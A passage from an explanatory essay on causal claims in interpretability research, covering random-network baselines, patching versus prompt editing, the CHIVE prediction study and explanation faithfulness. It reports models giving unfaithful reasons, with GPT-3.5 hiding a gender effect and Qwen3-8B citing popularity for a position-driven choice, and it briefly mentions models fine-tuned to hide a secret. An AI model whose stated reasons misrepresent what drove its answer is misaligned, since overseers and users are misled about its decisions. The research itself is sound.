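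Researchers should specify which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. If several are equally good, researchers should report all of them. For the two-component system, they would report that either A or B is sufficient. They should also report how much the result varies with the sample of prompts, and compare it with what the same method finds in a network that can't contain the mechanism.

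For example, the paper tests whether a simple classifier can tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an early language model. It did much better than chance at every layer. But classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the real model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs. The classifier's success therefore wasn't evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment. This experiment only read activations, but researchers can also run patching methods, which change activations, on random networks for comparison.

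People often reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do or helps people control it. They mention a dispute over a patching method. Critics said the method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still supported prediction and control.

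This is a reasonable standard, but it doesn't remove the need for statistics, since an explanation can also appear useful by chance. It also makes the choice of explanation depend on the intended use. In the system with A and B, the explanation "the output copies A" correctly predicts the output for every input. It also correctly implies that setting A to 1 turns the output on. But it is an unreliable guide to turning the output off, because when the input is 1, B keeps the output on even if A is set to 0.

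## Comparing behavioural estimates with mechanistic evidence

If one researcher edits prompts and another patches activations in the same model, they may report different causes for the same answer. Both can be right, because they measured different quantities.

### Two networks with the same table

Suppose two small networks read a person's sex and education and give these probabilities of a high salary:

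| | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 20% | 50% |
| Man | 30% | 60% |

Network A has a sex unit (1 for a man, 0 for a woman) and an education unit (1 for a degree, 0 for no degree). Its output is 20%, plus 10 percentage points if the sex unit is 1 and 30 percentage points if the education unit is 1. Network B has only one unit, a score that rises by 1 for a man and by 3 for a degree. Its output is 20%, plus the score times 10 percentage points.

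Behavioural experiments on these four inputs cannot distinguish the two networks, because in both, being a man adds 10 percentage points to the output and having a degree adds 30. To distinguish them by patching, we start with a run about a woman without a degree and copy in activations from a run about a man with a degree. In network A, copying the sex unit raises the output from 20% to 30%, and copying the education unit instead raises it to 50%. In network B, copying the score raises the output to 60%, because the score depends on both sex and education.

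Several different mechanisms can produce the same table of outputs, just as hospital records can be consistent with more than one treatment effect. The exhaustive search for XOR circuits in trained networks found dozens that computed the same table perfectly.

The mechanism matters to a developer who wants to remove the salary gap. In network A, fixing the sex unit at 0 removes the gap and preserves the effect of education, whereas fixing the score in network B removes both. The networks could also differ on inputs outside the table. If network A detects sex only from pronouns and network B also detects it from first names, prompts with a first name and no pronoun would show a gap only in network B.

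### Direct in the diagram, mediated in the network

In a population diagram, a direct effect of sex on salary is one that doesn't pass through the mediators in the diagram, such as education and employment. This definition doesn't depend on how the effect passes through a model's activations. Suppose a prompt states a person's age, education and job, and changing "man" to "woman" raises the probability of a low salary by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that running the "man" prompt with one layer's activations copied from the "woman" prompt raises the probability by 8 points. The 10-point effect is entirely direct in the diagram because the prompt holds education and employment fixed, even though there is an 8-point indirect effect through that layer.

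These results are compatible because they involve different mediators. A prompt can influence the output only through activations, so if we count all activations as mediators, the direct effect of any word is zero.

A behavioural effect can also be zero because strong effects inside the network cancel out. Suppose one attention head raises the probability of a low salary for women by 15 percentage points and another, perhaps because of safety training, lowers it by 15. A prompt audit would find no difference between men and women even though a patching study would find two heads that respond to sex, and both findings would be correct. If the second head doesn't respond to prompts in another language, the difference could reappear in that language.

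Behavioural and mechanistic evidence may also concern different systems. Patching measures an effect inside the model, while a decomposition of generated stories usually describes effects in the world those stories portray.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusals of harmful requests to show what different experiments can establish. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse, then that layer contains information about refusal, though the network might not use it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, then those activations affect refusal on the tested prompts. This doesn't show that they are the only refusal mechanism, or that the same change would work against a new kind of attack.

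| Experiment | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the prompt | This change of input shifts the output by this much on these prompts | A particular component produces the shift |
| Read the activations | Information about the concept is present here | The output depends on that information |
| Patch a component | This replacement shifts the output by this much in these runs | No other component could do the same |
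| Repeat any of these on new kinds of input | The result carries over to those kinds | The result carries over to all others |

Joshi and colleagues also consider counterfactual claims about a single prompt, such as which change of activations would have made the model refuse a particular request. They regard these claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic when the claim specifies an exact change, because anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt with that change and the same random seed. Their warning is fair for claims about concepts, such as "if the model had recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused". Many different changes of activations could correspond to that recognition, and they might not all lead to a refusal.

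### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

If reading a model's activations reveals why it behaved as it did, it should help people predict what the model would do with a slightly different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in August 2026 in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave a range of 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

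Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, finds such cases in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. **Investigate.** An agent tries roughly 10–15 edits to the prompt, with 30 new responses for each, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
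4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and the pipeline discards weakly supported cases.

The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a specific edit would change the behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by at most 15. Filtering out vague or confounded cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

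A predictor, another language model, read the original conversation and the proposed edit and gave the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The tool was an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into features with short labels. The table gives the results for Gemma as AUROC, the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one (0.5 for guessing).

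| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools led to better predictions than the transcript did, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers used all 4,433 claims about Gemma without filtering them.

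The tools did affect the predictions. The natural-language autoencoder mainly made Opus predict no effect more often. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

An accurate description can mislead a predictor. In one failure, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. In an early run, these descriptions lowered the predictor's probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32.

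### Why the tools helped with fine-tuned models

Earlier studies found the same kinds of tools useful for auditing models that had been narrowly fine-tuned to have one hidden habit or secret. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such training often leaves obvious traces in the activations. For example, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts active at the start of its reply and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation.

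The causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt. The tools' output included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the autoencoder's descriptions for only three. Weaker clues were common, but adding them to the transcript-based predictions improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

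This result covers reading activations, not patching them. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. They can't tell whether the causal link is missing from the activations or current tools fail to extract it. The test also favours predicting from the transcript, because every claim is about a prompt edit, so the predictor can see the proposed cause there.

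The tools may add little even when they are used to suggest causes that nobody has thought of. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published cases in which an autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. Given only a description of the behaviour, two Claude models named the same cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts at each case.

Developers also use these tools where no one can run a clean experiment, for example to judge whether a model considered a way around its permissions legitimate. A finding that it did is reassuring only if the model would have behaved differently had it considered the method illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools only as suggestive evidence, though they still see value in the tools as evidence about internal states.

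A model might be able to use its own internal states better than an outside tool can. In a test of this, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same 23,944 examples to predict how prompt edits would affect Qwen, and the test was then repeated with Llama as the target. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so any advantage from direct access to its own activations was too small to detect.

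### Predicting correct answers on unfamiliar inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), internal evidence did much better at predicting whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is correct. The method intervenes on the model's activations.

Huang and colleagues' method is easiest to follow in the name task about Anna and Tom, where the model has to work out whether the right name came first or second. They begin by finding where the model represents this position. A search procedure adjusts a subspace, a set of directions in the activations, until copying the values along those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer as expected. If the copied position is "first", the model should switch to the first name in the receiving prompt.

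*Counterfactual simulation* predicts whether a model's answer to a new prompt is correct. It copies the prompt's position subspace into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If those answers then change as expected, the model has probably used its normal mechanism on the new prompt, so the method predicts that its answer to that prompt is correct.

They tested it on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks and two unfamiliar versions of each. The table compares it with the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities the model gave its own output, and with a probe, a classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. The figures are again AUROC, and the confidence column uses the best of four ways to calculate confidence.

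| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Completing the right name, with names from another language | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Recalling facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, with distracting text | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

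Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Scores on familiar prompts predicted performance in unfamiliar settings poorly. The probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation on the original price questions (0.96 against 0.91), but its score fell by a third when the currency changed, while that of counterfactual simulation fell very little.

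Choosing the right activations explains only part of the advantage. Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations that carry the causal variables. It beat the last-token probe in all six unfamiliar versions of the price, name and fact tasks, but it scored only 0.69 when the currency changed. The two probes were almost equal on the other two tasks, probably because the causal variable is at the last token in those tasks. Copying the activations into other prompts seems to have provided information that the probe did not get from the activations alone.

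The method also depends on knowing a mechanism in advance. Researchers had already worked out how models solve the name and price tasks. But the exam questions have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format, and the method was no better than confidence on familiar versions of them.

A component can pass a patching test and still be a poor predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. Copying some early-layer activations changed the answer almost exactly as expected, yet those activations revealed little about correctness. Huang and colleagues suggest that the network computes these early steps easily whether its final answer is right or wrong. In the price task, for example, a network could represent the lower limit perfectly and then fail at the comparison. A patch would still show that the limit matters, even though the mistake happens later.

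These findings are compatible with the failure of the tools in CHIVE. Huang and colleagues could intervene and knew which variable to look for, whereas CHIVE's predictors could only read activations and were given a new behaviour each time. The baselines also differed from CHIVE's, because Huang and colleagues compared their method with confidence scores and probes, not with a strong language model that reads the prompt and the answer. For a question about whether $12 lies between $8 and $15, such a model could check the arithmetic. A fair test of whether internal evidence adds anything would include a comparison with such a model.

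### Testing the reasons a model gives

Behavioural experiments can also test a model's account of its reasons. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 responses. When they swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

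One method for measuring the faithfulness of a model's explanations compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The *causal concept effect* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answer distributions before and after an edit to the concept, averaged over edits. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations in which the model gives the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these numbers across concepts, and it is high when the model mentions the concepts that affect its answers and omits the others.

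One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent" or that it can't be determined. The results were:

| | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
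| The event | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. Its cautious answers therefore depended partly on the information about wealth, which its explanations left out. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which is plausible, but editing the prompt can't establish where the caution came from.

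Across 30 questions about social bias, the faithfulness scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking is uncertain. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of omission. GPT-3.5 scored highest, but its explanations more often left out the influence of social bias, while GPT-4o's more often left out the effect of safety measures. Because the score is a correlation, it is hard to interpret when all the effects are small. On the bake-sale question, Claude's three effects all round to 0.03, yet its score is 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.

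Newer models can still give misleading reasons. CHIVE found that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, always chose *Phineas and Ferb* when it was at the top of a list of 14 shows, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show was at the bottom of the same list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### When concepts can't change separately

Matton and colleagues want to estimate the direct effect of each concept, because they expect an explanation to name the considerations that directly influenced the answer. They therefore assume that one can change each concept while holding the others fixed. This assumption can make an honest explanation look unfaithful.

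Suppose a model recommends therapy if a patient has a diagnosis of anorexia or refuses to eat, and one patient has both. Removing either fact alone leaves the recommendation unchanged, so a method that removes one fact at a time finds zero effect for each. An explanation that cites both facts would be accurate, but the method would count both as false reasons. The same problem arises when removing one of two model components if either is enough to produce the output.

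Something similar may have happened with a medical exam question about a young woman with anorexia. All three models always cited the eating disorder, but removing it had an effect of at most 0.04. The question still said that she refused meals and considered herself fat, so the models could easily have inferred the diagnosis. Matton and colleagues note this weakness and suggest changing related concepts together. Replacing a fact is also safer than deleting it, because the new value leaves less for the model to infer.

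Effects that the method missed don't explain every mismatch. In the same question, removing the statement that the patient was alert and oriented changed Claude's most common answer from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient care, yet none of its explanations had mentioned her mental state. This effect is too large for the method to have missed.

Sometimes two concepts overlap so much that one can't be edited without changing the other. Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify concepts and edit the questions. In a question about a heart attack, it listed the patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit as separate concepts, but both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. GPT-4o also made editing mistakes. In one question, it was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but swapped their genders too. Matton and colleagues found errors in 6% of 50 edited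 questions about social bias and 10% of 50 medical ones.

Even a perfect faithfulness score would describe only inputs and outputs. Networks A and B could both output the explanation "I considered sex and education", and prompt edits would confirm it in both, but we still couldn't tell from the explanation whether one unit or two carried the information.

### Reporting a causal claim

Two position papers from 2026 call for more precise causal claims in interpretability research. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they estimate, the interventions they consider, and the explanations their evidence can't distinguish. For the salary table, those explanations would include networks A and B. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, explain what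 identifies the effect, list the assumptions, test or stress them, and discuss what follows if they fail. They emphasize that a good score on a validation measure doesn't establish that the assumptions hold.

Both papers offer evidence that current practice falls short, though neither measures the problem precisely. Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers. The share that could be read as stronger than the evidence was 53.5% in the main classification, but 41.9% when the same model repeated the work with a fixed prompt. Lin and Liu found no section on identification assumptions in any of ten hand-picked papers. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders for the larger set read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have seen such a section in the main text.

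The recommendations fit on one page. The table applies them to the randomNum mistake and to the position subspace in the name task:

| | Behavioural claim | Mechanistic claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The parameter names lead Gemma 3 27B to misstate the range in this prompt | A certain subspace in Llama 3 8B Instruct carries the position of the right name |
| Quantity | Change in the share of responses with the mistake | Share of runs in which the model gives the name at the copied position |
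| Intervention | Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and keep the rest of the program | Copy only this subspace from another prompt |
| Main assumptions | The new names change nothing else that matters, and the classifier recognises the mistake | The subspace carries the position and not the name itself, and copying it doesn't activate a dormant pathway |
| Stress test | Try other names. The mistake occurs in about 10% of responses with "multiplier" and "offset" and 57% with "upper" and "lower" | Try names from another language. Copying still separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (0.997) |
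| What would change the conclusion | A mistake rate near 87% with other neutral names | Equally good results from an unrelated subspace or a network with random weights |

The behavioural effect is a fall of 83 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14. In the behavioural stress test, "multiplier" and "offset" prevented the mistake nearly as well as very short names, so the names don't have to be very short. The experiment supports a claim about this prompt, but a claim about how Gemma reads code in general would require testing many other functions. The mechanistic stress test shows that the mechanism carries over to new names, but not that the subspace is the only place where the network represents position.

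When a claim fails a stress test, a narrower version often survives. Lin and Liu apply their procedure to the published circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small, and list the assumptions that the circuit includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate parallel ones, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. The first assumption looks doubtful, because Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that heads outside the circuit also affect the result. Calling the circuit "the mechanism" therefore goes too far. The narrower claim that removing the circuit makes the model worse on the tested prompts still holds, because it doesn't require the circuit to be complete.
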